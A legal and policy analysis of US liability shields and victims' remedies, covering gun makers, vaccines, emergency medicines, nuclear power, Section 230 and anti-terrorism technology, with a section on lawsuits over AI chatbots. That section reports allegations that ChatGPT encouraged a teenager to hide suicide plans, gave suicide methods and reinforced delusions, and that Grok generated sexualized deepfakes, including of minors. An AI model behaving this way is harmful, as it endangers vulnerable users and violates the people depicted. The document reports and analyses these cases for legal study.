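In 2022, while the American suit was still pending, Mexico asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for an advisory opinion. Its sixth question, which closely fits the gun makers' statute, was whether a state can give arms companies procedural immunity from suits by victims without breaching the American Convention on Human Rights, whose Articles 8 and 25 guarantee a hearing and judicial protection. Mexico also cited the duty to provide a remedy under the UN treaty on civil and political rights. Unlike the Convention, that treaty binds the United States, so an answer on this point would have concerned an American obligation.

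The court received 64 submissions, and only those of the United States and the National Shooting Sports Foundation opposed Mexico. The foundation urged the judges not to issue an opinion. It argued that Mexico was litigating the same issues in a US court, wanted the judges to settle disputed facts, and was trying to bypass all three branches of the American government. On the other side, the International Commission of Jurists and Due Process of Law Foundation wanted states to repeal laws that obstruct the investigation of human rights violations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

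The Inter-American Court of Human Rights adopted Advisory Opinion OC-30/25 on illicit firearms trafficking on 3 December 2025 and issued it on 5 March 2026 (Neff 2026, *Inter-American Court of Human Rights Issues Opinion on Illicit Firearms Trafficking*). The judges avoided the sixth question. A commentary in EJIL: Talk!'s *Organization of American States* calls this omission central to the opinion because it leaves unresolved whether victims can obtain a remedy when national law bars their claims from the outset. The commentary adds that the court developed much of the framework needed to answer the question.

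Both sides claimed the result. Jonathan Lowy, who had represented Mexico in its suit against the manufacturers, told ICIJ that the opinion "makes clear" that the American statute is contrary to basic principles of human rights law. Keane replied that the court had not even criticised such laws, and had not named any American company. Keane is right about what the court decided. The Just Security article, whose author is legal adviser to Mexico's foreign ministry, says the opinion is "in stark contrast" with the statute. That comparison appears to be the adviser's own, since the article cites paragraph numbers for the court's findings but none for the comparison.

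Those findings still matter for immunity laws. By the adviser's account, paragraph 91 requires states to ensure that private companies adopt compliance measures to avoid or reduce the risk that their activities lead to human rights violations. In paragraph 92, the court linked this to a broader expectation that companies take preventive measures on their own initiative. Paragraphs 97 to 99 call for mitigation measures and mechanisms of accountability for damage, which states must regulate and companies must carry out.

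Paragraph 102 comes closest to the sixth question. It says states must provide effective judicial remedies for harm to human rights, including cross-border harm and harm by third parties, where someone can show a failure of due diligence in prevention. A victim can hardly show this if a statute ends her case before she has seen any evidence. The court did not say so, but a broad procedural immunity would therefore be difficult to reconcile with that duty. A narrower law that still allowed claims for proven lack of diligence might be acceptable.

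In a concurring opinion, Judge Ricardo Pérez Manrique went further, arguing that a state which fails to regulate its arms industry may be responsible for violations committed abroad with diverted weapons, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *The Inter‑American Court's Warning Shot*. He also called for holding parent companies liable for abuses in their supply chains and for letting courts hear cases that would otherwise have no forum.

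The opinion is not formally binding, although it may influence later cases against countries that have accepted the court's jurisdiction. The United States has not accepted it, so nobody can bring a case against the country there over the gun statute. The opinion is useful for AI mainly because it addresses what a state must require of private manufacturers whose products other people misuse. The court's earlier rulings on amnesties mostly concerned soldiers and police.

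The six questions give a mixed result for the gun statute. The harm is death and serious injury. Prosecutors can charge a manufacturer that commits a crime, federal inspectors can revoke licences, and the exceptions allow some civil suits. The facts are harder to establish, partly because Congress has restricted the use of federal gun-tracing data in civil suits since 2003. Victims can get reparation from the industry only if their case fits an exception. State funds for crime victims may pay something, but usually within low limits. Congress had a legitimate aim, since it is reasonable to protect a law-abiding seller from paying for a stranger's crime. But the statute never expires, and it excuses a manufacturer that recklessly supplies a suspect dealer without knowingly breaking any statute.

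It is unclear how often the remaining channels work. Keane cites a federal study in which 136 of about 9,700 trafficking investigations from 2017 to 2021 involved a licensed dealer, and takes this as evidence that dealers are rarely to blame. But the count could also be low because dealers are seldom investigated.

On the whole, the statute restricts remedy but falls short of impunity, because prosecutions remain possible and the Sandy Hook families obtained a settlement. It comes closer to impunity where a manufacturer's conduct is dangerous but breaks no specific law, since a negligence suit might have been the only way to hold the manufacturer accountable. States can narrow that gap by passing laws whose knowing violation fits the statute's exception. New York did this in 2021 by requiring gun companies to use reasonable controls, and a federal appeals court upheld the law in July 2025.

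### A fund for vaccine injuries

In the early 1980s, parents sued the makers of the whooping cough vaccine over brain damage that they attributed to it. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress feared shortages, and in 1986 it passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program.

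An injured person, or a child's parents, must first file a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims. The government defends the case, and the manufacturer takes no part. A judicial officer called a special master decides whether the vaccine caused the injury, and the petitioner does not have to prove fault. An official table lists injuries known to follow particular vaccines within set periods. If the petitioner's injury is on the table and began in time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. In all other cases, the petitioner must prove causation. Compensation comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

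The programme pays for lost earnings and, with no upper limit, for care that insurance doesn't cover. It pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. Congress set both amounts in 1986 and has never raised them. If they had kept up with prices, each would now exceed $700,000. The programme also pays reasonable lawyers' fees, even for many petitioners who lose, which makes it far easier to find a lawyer.

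By mid-2025, people had filed more than 28,000 petitions with the US vaccine injury compensation programme, which opened in 1988, according to the US health department. About 12,000 had led to compensation and about 13,000 had failed, including more than 5,000 that blamed vaccines for autism. The programme had paid out over $5 billion including lawyers' fees, or more than $400,000 for each successful petition. Most awards in recent years are settlements in which the government does not accept that the vaccine caused the injury, so a family may be compensated without ever getting a finding on what happened.

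A dissatisfied petitioner can reject the award and sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court has narrowed this route. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), it held by six votes to two that the Act bars every claim that a vaccine should have had a safer design. People can still sue over a contaminated batch and, in some cases, over inadequate warnings to doctors. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that nobody would now ensure that manufacturers improve their designs as the science advances. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can withdraw a vaccine's licence, but she did not think this replaced the pressure of lawsuits.

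Judged by the six questions, the programme is compatible with human rights standards. Its aim of keeping vaccines available is unusually well documented, and it pays substantial sums. Regulators can investigate and sanction manufacturers, prosecutors can charge them, and some lawsuits are still allowed. The main weakness is that the special masters who decide whether a vaccine caused an injury have no reason to ask what the manufacturer knew. If regulators stopped investigating that, the programme would become more like a restricted remedy, however generous its payments.

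### Emergency medicines: a much weaker fund

Congress took a different approach to emergencies in the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005. When the health secretary issues a declaration, companies, officials and medical staff become immune from nearly all claims for losses caused by the drugs, vaccines and devices named in the declaration. Covid-19 products were the law's largest test. Injured people can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which works very differently from the older fund.

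Applicants must file within one year of receiving the product, compared with three years from the first symptom under the vaccine programme. They must show causation by "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence", a demanding standard for a product that may be only months old. Health department staff decide the claims without a hearing. An unsuccessful applicant can ask the department to reconsider but cannot appeal to a court, and the programme pays no lawyers' fees.

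Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported in December 2024 that people had filed about 13,300 claims over Covid-19 products by June of that year. The department had decided about a quarter of them, found roughly 3 per cent of those eligible, and paid about $400,000 in total. Many claims probably deserved to fail, because an illness that follows a vaccination is not necessarily caused by it. But the vaccine programme faces the same difficulty and has compensated nearly half of the petitions it has decided.

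The Act still allows one kind of lawsuit, for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, a stricter standard than recklessness. The claimant must generally apply to the fund first, then sue in a federal court in Washington and prove her case by clear and convincing evidence. If the FDA regulates the conduct, she usually cannot win unless the government has already taken enforcement action over it. Her claim then depends on a decision by officials, who may have bought the product and urged people to take it.

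This remedy is restricted, and for many applicants it amounts to a denial of remedy. A government facing a pandemic has a strong reason to offer manufacturers immunity. The declarations also have end dates, though the department has extended the one for Covid-19 to the end of 2029. The need for speed can justify protecting a company that has had little time for testing, but it does not justify deciding claims without judicial review years later. The shield does not amount to impunity, because regulators and prosecutors can still act against a company, but a victim has almost no means of making them do so.

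### Nuclear power: a cap with money behind it

In the 1950s, private companies would not build nuclear plants without a limit on their liability, and insurers would not sell them enough cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 was meant as a temporary solution. Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, through the end of 2065.

The operator of each large reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. With about 95 reactors taking part, the two layers total roughly $16.3 billion. Operators pay at most about $25 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full second layer could take almost seven years.

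That total is also the limit of the industry's liability. Congress has promised to review any accident whose claims exceed the limit and to take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public fully, but a later Congress would still have to approve the money. The promise helped persuade the Supreme Court to uphold the cap in 1978, when it stood at $560 million. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, several times the American pool.

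Unlike the vaccine programme, the Price-Anderson Act lets people sue from the start. A federal court hears the claims and mostly applies the law of the state where the accident happened. For the most serious accidents, operators give up several defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides which accidents qualify, and it decided that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 did not.

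Insurers paid about $71 million over Three Mile Island, including living expenses for families who had left the area. About 2,000 people sued over cancers and other illnesses. They lost after years of litigation because the trial judge found too little evidence that they had received harmful doses of radiation. The plaintiffs did have access to records and expert witnesses. A presidential commission had separately investigated the accident and criticised the operator and the regulator.

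The nuclear scheme is compatible with human rights standards for any accident the pool can cover, because it compensates victims without replacing an inquiry into the accident, and the regulator can still shut a plant. If damages exceeded the cap, victims would have a restricted remedy, because their full compensation would depend on a political decision made after the disaster.

### What one injured person could obtain

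To compare the schemes, suppose the stroke patient's care will cost $3 million beyond what insurance covers, and she loses a salary of $60,000 a year for twenty years, or $1.2 million in total. The amounts below ignore taxes and the discount that courts apply to future losses.

| Scheme | Care and lost pay | Pain and suffering | If she dies | What she must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun makers' statute | Nothing from the maker, unless an exception applies | Same | Same | That her claim fits an exception |
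| Vaccine programme | About $4.2 million | Up to $250,000 | $250,000 | Causation, which the law presumes for listed injuries |
| PREP Act programme | About $3.8 million | Nothing | About $450,000 | Causation, by compelling evidence |
| Price-Anderson | $4.2 million, while the pool lasts | As state law allows | As state law allows | Causation, and often fault |

The emergency programme's statutory benefits nearly match those of the vaccine programme. It replaces two-thirds of the salary of a worker without dependants, up to $50,000 a year, and its death benefit is larger. But about 3 per cent of decided Covid-19 claims were found eligible, compared with almost half of the petitions decided under the vaccine programme.

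Under Price-Anderson, her award depends on how many other people the accident has hurt. If 2,000 people had losses like hers, their claims for care and lost pay would total $8.4 billion, and the pool could cover them. If 10,000 people did, the total would be $42 billion, and each would receive less than 40 per cent of their losses unless Congress approved more money.

### Proposals to copy these schemes for AI

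Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI risk and insurance, makes a detailed case for the nuclear model in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Trout proposes that developers of the most advanced AI models bear strict but limited liability for catastrophes, and that the law require them to insure against it. A developer may be unable to pay for a disaster it causes, so the threat of a lawsuit does too little to make it careful. An insurer with its own money at stake would study the risks, monitor the developer and press for safer practices, as nuclear insurers do when they inspect plants. In a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout suggests that the government cover losses that no private insurer would accept, and charge each developer a fee based on the risk it creates.

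*Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (George Maliha, Sara Gerke and colleagues, 2021) discusses the vaccine programme as a possible model for some medical AI. A specialised no-fault system could spare patients and doctors a long dispute over whether the hospital, the doctor or the developer was to blame. The stroke patient would have much to gain, since she might otherwise have to sue both the hospital and the developer to find out which had to pay.

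The main objection is that a cap or a fund weakens a developer's reason to take care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award punitive damages in smaller cases where the system's behaviour showed that it could have done far worse. His reason is that some AI disasters would be so large that no court could make the developer pay for them afterwards. A statutory cap set too low would defeat that plan. Trout answers that insurers can charge risky developers more before anything goes wrong, but this works only if they can estimate the risk, and they have little experience of AI catastrophes.

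The older schemes also covered harms that were easier to define and trace. Scientists can list the injuries that a vaccine is known to cause, and a reactor has a known owner and location. An AI system may miss a stroke, reject a job applicant or help someone commit fraud, and many firms may have modified it. A single table of injuries could not cover all these harms. A fund limited to one use, such as triage software in hospitals, would be far more practical than a fund for AI in general.

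Even a narrow fund would need a body with the power and staff to demand a developer's test records and give its findings to victims. The vaccine programme largely leaves this work to its regulator. The FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had such powers over their industries, but many AI systems have no comparable regulator. Some American bills would shield AI developers without creating a fund, which would leave victims in a position closer to that of someone shot with a trafficked gun than to that of a child injured by a vaccine.

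## Section 230 and lawsuits over AI chatbots

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the statute that ended the iCloud suit against Apple, in 1996 for online services that carry other people's words. Like the gun makers' statute, it shields a company from liability for someone else's wrongdoing and provides no compensation fund for the victim. It might also protect chatbot companies, but it fits them badly because the harmful words may come from the company's own system.

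### How the statute works

In 1995 a New York judge held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. A service that never looked at its boards would have been safer, and Congress wanted to end that penalty for moderating. The central sentence of Section 230 bars courts from treating a provider or user of an interactive computer service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". In an example from the magazine Reason, if one person defames another on Facebook, the author is responsible and Facebook's owner, Meta, is not.

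*In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists three requirements for Section 230 immunity. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, a term that covers nearly any website or app. The claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the disputed information, and someone else must have provided that information. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, so a post can have two providers. A company that helped develop a post has no protection for it.

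Courts read the protection broadly from the start. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted notices on the online service AOL advertising T-shirts that joked about the attack. The notices gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them. Angry strangers called him, at one point about every two minutes, and some threatened to kill him. He asked AOL to take the notices down, but new ones kept appearing, so he sued AOL for negligence. Under older defamation law, a bookseller who knew a book was defamatory could be liable for selling it, and Zeran argued that AOL was in the same position once he had complained.

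In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled against Zeran. It feared that if a complaint alone could make services liable, they would delete anything that anyone objected to. Zeran never identified the person who had posted the notices, and he also lost a suit against a radio station that had read one on air. Other courts adopted the ruling, so a service usually keeps its protection even if it knew about the harm and did nothing.

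The leading test for whether a site merely hosts a post or helps to develop it comes from a 2008 decision about Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it matched people by their answers. The appeals court for the western states held that a site helps develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done that by requiring the answers. It kept its protection for an open comments box, where users wrote whatever they liked. Four years later it won the case anyway, because the court decided that housing discrimination law did not cover the choice of a flatmate.

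Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or electronic privacy statutes, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for some sex trafficking cases. It has no general exception for state criminal law. States can enforce laws consistent with Section 230, but a state charge that conflicts with it may fail just as a private claim would. Courts have mostly limited the exception for federal criminal law to prosecutions, so a victim who sues over a federal crime usually cannot rely on it.

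### Whether it covers what a model writes

The best argument for covering AI output rests on Section 230's definitions, which extend protection to providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or that searches, reorganizes or translates it. A language model arguably does all of this with text that other people wrote. It produces nothing until a user asks, and no employee chooses the words. Crowell & Moring points to *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a federal judge held that a platform does not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate posts. A more practical argument is that a developer that risked a trial over every false sentence might make its chatbot refuse to discuss medicine or any living person, which would also deprive users of good answers.

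The case against coverage rests on the word "another". If nobody else supplied a chatbot's sentence, there is no other provider to hold responsible for it. *Defamation by chatbot*, by the lawyer Krista Baughman (2026), argues for this reason that Section 230 does not protect chatbots. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a poem or polemic composed by AI goes beyond picking and digesting content and so falls outside the statute. The two politicians who wrote the statute, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. A remark at a hearing and legislators' later opinions do not bind courts, but they fit the text better than the argument for coverage does. The definition of protected software determines which companies can invoke Section 230, but it does not make sentences a company produces itself count as another provider's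 content.

Whether Section 230 applies may still depend on the output. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a local surgeon, and it quotes a newspaper article that falsely says she operated while drunk. The newspaper wrote the falsehood, and the chatbot passed it on much as a search engine would. Section 230 probably protects the AI company, and the surgeon can sue the newspaper.

Suppose the newspaper reported that a hospital board had cleared the surgeon, but the chatbot's summary stated that the board had found her guilty. The model introduced the error, so the company's defence is weak. It would be stronger if the summary had accurately condensed a false article. In 2016 an appeals court protected Google after an automated search extract placed a man's name beside words about child indecency from an unrelated case. But Google's program had only trimmed existing text, whereas a model writes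 new sentences.

The easiest case is newly composed advice, where Section 230 should not protect the company. If a woman tells a chatbot that her arm is numb and her speech is slurred, and it tells her to sleep it off, she has supplied the symptoms, but it would be perverse to say she wrote the advice that injured her.

In March 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, issued two rulings on the same day about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs said that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false statements after the scammers told it what they wanted to promote. Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because the language, though inspired by the scammers, was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth*, he ruled that Section 230 barred claims that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements the scammers wrote. In *Section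 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) says that one reading of *Bouck* is that the statute does not protect new AI output but still covers verbatim copies of other people's material.

The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June, because they had argued that Meta helped make false statements that led them to buy shares, and a federal law bars such claims under state law. Plaintiffs who get past Section 230 can therefore lose on other grounds. Seeborg was also a trial judge ruling on allegations, and other courts do not have to follow him. Still, the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the statute to generative AI, at least when a defendant asks for early dismissal.

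Claimants can also avoid the question by suing over a product's design instead of its words. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The appeals court let the case proceed because the complaint was about a dangerous feature, not published content. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that design claims have sometimes gotten past Section 230 where claims about published information have had difficulty. Almost every family suing over a chatbot now pleads its case this way.

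### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to a companion chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

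Character Technologies did not raise Section 230, as Fortune (2025) reported. It relied mainly on free speech, arguing that the First Amendment protects the conversations its users have with the characters. It also argued that the app was a service and not a product, so that product liability did not apply. (New legislation in the European Union settles that question by treating software as a product.)

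In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She did not rule that the chatbot itself was a product, although some headlines said she had, and Mondaq describes the question as still open when the case ended. Google also had to stay in the case. According to Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law, this was because Conway found sufficient allegations that Google had significantly helped Character.AI and knew of the dangers. The parties settled in January 2026, before any court decided whether the design had caused the boy's death.

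*Raine v. OpenAI* is still pending. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for product liability, negligence and wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to hide his plans from them and gave him information about suicide methods. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages but nobody intervened. OpenAI answered that he had broken its terms of use and evaded its safeguards, and that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT. It also said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. According to press accounts, OpenAI's answer also listed Section 230 among its defences, but no reported ruling has addressed that defence.

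In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and told people how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Lawyers filed three more suits in October and expect them to join the group, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). One concerns the suicide of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who the lawyers say had no history of mental health problems. The other two plaintiffs survived what they call AI-induced psychosis. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI has also failed to end a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that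 she was spying on him.

Causation may be a bigger obstacle than Section 230. American courts traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own act rather than the result of a defendant's carelessness, though they recognize exceptions. A family must show that the conversations made a difference, often for someone who was already unwell. OpenAI raises a similar problem in the Florida State University case, where it claims it could not foresee the shooting. Google makes a different objection in a father's suit over its chatbot, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If courts accept that argument, claimants will have to prove negligence.

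### Sexual deepfakes made with Grok

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI. On 2 January 2026 a woman in South Carolina posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on Musk's social network X. The next day she found that Grok had made and publicly posted an altered image of her, which Tech Policy Press describes as showing her in a revealing bikini. She sued on 23 January on behalf of everyone in her position. Her eleven claims include product liability, negligence, defamation and invasion of privacy.

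Three more people have joined her, including a man who posted a shirtless photograph and a woman whose father allegedly used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a child. The company asked the court to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and to move it to northern Texas, where X's terms require users to sue. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company argued the three plaintiffs who used X had accepted those terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use the site. The judge refused both requests in late September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

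In March three teenagers from Tennessee sued over sexual images that Grok allegedly made from their photographs. They say the person who spread the images used another company's app that ran on xAI's technology. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2026) brought claims under California law, the federal trafficking statute and Masha's Law, which gives victims of child sexual abuse material a right to damages. If Section 230 applied, the trafficking claim might fit the 2018 exception, but the Masha's Law claim would probably not fit the exception for criminal law. The teenagers' better argument is that Grok generated the images, so they did not come from another provider. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, identified the suit as a possible test of Section 230. The reported rulings in the Grok suits have so far concerned venue, timing and anonymity,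 not Section 230.

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, has been less successful at keeping her case out of Texas. She sued in New York in January, arguing that Grok was a defective product, and xAI responded by suing her in Texas for breaching its terms. St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that the terms should not apply because her complaint is about images made of her without her consent, not about her own use of the platform. A New York judge ordered her case transferred to Texas and in July refused to delay the transfer while she asked an appeals court to intervene, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

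xAI blames its users, and in July it sued one of them. Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors, had allegedly used Grok to make abuse images. xAI wants him to pay what his victims' lawsuits cost it, under a clause in its terms. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes xAI's complaint, which cites 73,604 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in 2026 and at least 244 arrests. These figures suggest that police do pursue users, but they do not show whether xAI released its image tool without reasonable safeguards.

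Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX on 23 November over what Oregon calls misleading assurances about Grok's safety. The company replied that offenders had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that it had quickly tightened them, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). Minnesota has banned AI products that generate nude images of real people. xAI is challenging the ban, which remains in force because a judge refused to suspend it, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

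### Contracts, evidence and cost

Many consumer contracts in the United States contain an arbitration clause, which requires customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of suing in court. Federal law makes courts enforce most of these clauses. The hearing is private, the claimant usually gets fewer of the company's documents than in a lawsuit, and courts rarely overturn the result. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have included such a clause, with 30 days to opt out. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, a mother testifying as Jane Doe said that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15. She said the company had also argued that it owed her at most $100.

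These clauses bind users more easily than bystanders. Someone who has never used Grok has not agreed to its terms, but Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* raises the possibility that a woman who asks Grok to remove an image accepts terms that require her to sue in Texas. Courts do not always enforce such terms. In August 2026 a California judge refused to apply Grok's terms in a privacy suit because neither the sign-up page nor the chat screen had displayed them clearly enough (PPC Land, 2026).

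Chat logs are usually the most important evidence, but getting them depends on luck. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations on his phone. Garcia (2025) told the Senate that Character.AI was withholding her son's last conversations as trade secrets. A court can order access quickly if someone brings a case. In April 2026 a woman said that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her, and within days a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Police may also have trouble getting evidence. In the expanded Tennessee suit, a woman from Wyoming alleges that her stepfather made more than 7,000 abuse images from a childhood photograph, and that xAI did not respond when investigators asked for them.

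Logs show what the chatbot wrote, but a claimant also has to explain why it wrote that and whether a safer design was feasible. Edelson PC, the firm that represents the Raines, has its own AI laboratory to test and reverse-engineer chatbots. Most injured people cannot pay for such work, so they depend on lawyers who take a share of the winnings. Suppose a patient lost $60,000 because of bad advice, her lawyer would take a third, and the experts would cost $100,000. A sensible lawyer would decline her case, however strong it was. Claimants in the death suits have found lawyers partly because the possible damages are large and the expense can be spread across many similar claims.

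### What a settlement leaves unknown

Garcia's settlement probably gave her more than many victims ever get, and it would be wrong to criticize her for taking it, because a trial would have taken years and she might have lost on causation. Human rights law does not require a victim to continue a lawsuit for the public's benefit. Whether the settlement met her own interest in the facts depends on what she had already learned. Unless she had obtained the logs and the company's safety records, she received compensation without an explanation. If she had obtained them, she may know most of what happened, even though she cannot talk about it.

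Her complaint, her testimony and Conway's ruling are public, and in late 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. But nobody outside the case knows what the company's staff understood about the risk to children, and no court has decided whether the app was defective, so the next family to sue has to start again. The Federal Trade Commission and Kentucky could still answer some of these questions, because a private settlement does not stop either of them. The commission, the main US consumer protection agency, demanded information from seven chatbot companies in September 2025, and Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026.

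Legislators can also limit secrecy directly. A Florida statute, unusual in the United States, voids agreements that conceal a public hazard, including a product that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. Whether this covers chatbots is untested. A rule like this lets victims keep the settlement amount private while the evidence of danger becomes public. That is a better compromise than banning confidential settlements, because some families want privacy and companies pay more for confidentiality.

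### The six questions

Section 230 covers claims over threats, sexual abuse and deaths, so it affects serious human rights harms. When someone else posted the material, its text leaves two main legal routes, a suit against the author and federal prosecution. It creates no compensation fund or inquiry, and when a court dismisses a case early, the victim usually never sees the company's records. Protecting open discussion online is a legitimate aim, and a service with millions of users cannot check every post. But the protection has no end date, and courts have extended it to companies that knew about the harm. Section 230 therefore restricts victims' access to a remedy, and for someone like Zeran, who cannot find the author, it comes close to denying one.

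Section 230 is harder to justify if a court extends it to advice that a chatbot composes. Congress could justify protecting AOL partly because the person who wrote the post was still liable. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice to its own user, there is no other author to sue. State enforcement would probably fail too, and a federal prosecutor could do nothing about a developer that was merely careless. Unless a federal regulator had power over the product, nobody could hold the company to account, which for the victim would amount to impunity. This is a strong reason to prefer the reading in *Bouck*. A Senate bill to repeal Section 230 would also remove the risk, but it would expose every website that hosts other people's posts to lawsuits over them.

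On that reading, the statute is compatible with human rights standards for composed output, because it does not bar the ordinary claims. The practical record is less reassuring, since no American court has reached a final judgment on whether a chatbot's design caused a user's death, and the most advanced case ended in a private settlement. Judges have, however, let several suits proceed, one has ordered a company to hand over logs within days, and state attorneys general have begun to act. A bereaved family with a specialist law firm has a working but slow remedy, while a patient with a $60,000 loss and an arbitration clause has a restricted remedy at best, for reasons unrelated to Section 230.

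## US protections for makers of security and military AI

Section 230 protects any company that fits its definitions, but the SAFETY Act of 2002 protects only sellers whose products the US government has reviewed and approved. Congress passed the SAFETY Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because it feared that companies would keep useful security products off the market rather than risk lawsuits after another attack. Suppliers to the armed forces mostly rely on separate defences that judges developed. The Supreme Court limited two of these defences in 2026.

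### The SAFETY Act's two levels of approval

A seller of anti-terrorism technology applies to the Department of Homeland Security for Designation, and can apply for a higher level, Certification, at the same time. The Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), affects only claims connected with an "act of terrorism" against which someone had deployed the product. For those claims, Designation has these effects:

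- The seller's total liability cannot exceed the insurance that the department requires it to carry.
- Courts cannot award punitive damages, or interest for the period before judgment.
- A victim can recover for pain and suffering only if she was physically hurt, and only in proportion to the seller's share of the blame.
- Her award shrinks by whatever she can get from other sources because of the attack, such as health insurance.

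The department cannot demand more insurance than the market offers at premiums that would not "unreasonably distort" the product's price. The cap therefore depends on what the seller can afford to insure, which may be far less than an attack would cost. Suppose the required cover is $20 million, and a failed scanner leaves 50 people with $1 million each in losses that nobody else will pay. Each could collect $400,000 from the seller. Unlike the nuclear scheme, the SAFETY Act has no industry-wide pool to help pay the rest.

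The Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) interpret the Act as allowing only one kind of suit over how the product performed, which must be brought in federal court against the seller alone. Under this interpretation, which courts do not have to accept, victims could not sue a stadium that had bought a good scanner and used it badly. The department argues that victims would otherwise sue the customers, who would then pass the claims back to the seller.

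Certification adds a presumption that the seller is entitled to the government contractor defence. That defence normally protects companies that build equipment to the government's design, but a certified seller may have designed the product itself and sold it to a buyer such as a shopping centre. The department reviews the design and decides whether the product will work as intended and is safe. A claimant can then defeat the presumption only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller submitted for the review. In the department's view, the presumption stops claims over defective design and failure to warn.

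The exception is narrow. Under the statute's wording, a company that answered every question honestly in 2025 and discovered a serious flaw in 2027 could keep the defence even if it warned nobody. A victim who suspects fraud would need the application file, but the department treats the whole file as confidential. A judge might order the seller to produce it, but the victim would first have to file a lawsuit that the Act presumes she will lose.

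### AI weapon detectors and a bag of crisps

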